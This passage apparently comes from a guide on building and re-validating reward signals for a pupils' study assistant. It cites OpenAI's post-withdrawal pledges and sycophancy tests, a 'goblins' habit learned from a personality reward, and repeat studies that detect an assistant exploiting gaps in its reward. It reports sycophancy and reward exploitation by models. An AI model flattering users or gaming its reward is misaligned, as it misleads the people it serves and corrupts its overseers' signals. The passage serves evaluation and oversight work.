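After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try models early.

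There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduces more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

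OpenAI also announced at least one subtle change. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its community forum, quotes a notice that GPT-5 would become warmer and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The poster complained that "Great question!" now appeared where it hadn't before.

Outside evidence is more mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but that it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. They also report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. This goal renews the pressure that had favoured the April update, though it doesn't break any of the promises.

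The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is the most important one. It is also the hardest to check, because the public rarely hears about a launch that didn't happen. To make its own promise easier to check, the invented team could ask two pupils and a teacher to use the trained assistant for an afternoon, let any of them delay the launch by describing a specific problem, and publish each objection with the team's response.

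A later case shows that new tests don't catch everything. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often. A reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without that personality. Researchers found the cause by comparing answers to the same task that did and did not contain the words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers that contained them.

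The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI took months to trace it. Complaints about an overfamiliar tone led to a first check in November 2025, and the link to the personality emerged only after GPT-5.4. By the time OpenAI removed the reward, GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it had the habit too. Correcting a reward therefore doesn't correct models already trained with it, or training data that contains their answers.

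### When to return to users

The hypothetical team should go back to pupils at least twice, before and after launch. Before launch, pupils should compare the trained assistant's answers with the original model's, because the first ranking test used answers from before training. A few weeks after launch, once teachers have returned some homework, the team should interview some pupils who use the assistant and some who have stopped.

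After that, a change in what people use the product for should prompt a new study. OpenAI writes that deeply personal advice had become a much more common use of ChatGPT than a year earlier, and that it hadn't been a primary focus. A reward built for factual questions can be wrong for such conversations even if nobody has altered it. If the study assistant starts receiving many essays, or messages from upset pupils, the original twenty interviews no longer cover its work. New features, a new base model or a new exam could also change what pupils need.

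A reward may also be out of date if its scores keep rising while survey answers stay flat, or if more complaints concern something that no criterion covers. An increase in "cannot assess" verdicts suggests that the criteria no longer fit the prompts. With a learned reward model, the team can rerun ARGO whenever it retrains the model on new data. Sodhi and colleagues recommend using ARGO to track how the preferences in the model shift.

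A repeat study can be small, but it needs enough pairs of answers to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the reward agreed with most pupils on 50 of 60 pairs (83%) in the autumn and on 42 of 60 new pairs (70%) in the spring. Even if the true rate of agreement had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. With 200 pairs each time, chance would very rarely produce the same fall.

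The spring pupils should judge some of the autumn answers as well as new ones. If the reward still matches their judgements on the old answers but not on the new ones, the assistant is probably exploiting a gap in the reward, and the team should repair the criteria or the grader. If the reward matches on neither set, pupils' needs have probably changed, and the team should interview them again before adjusting any weights.
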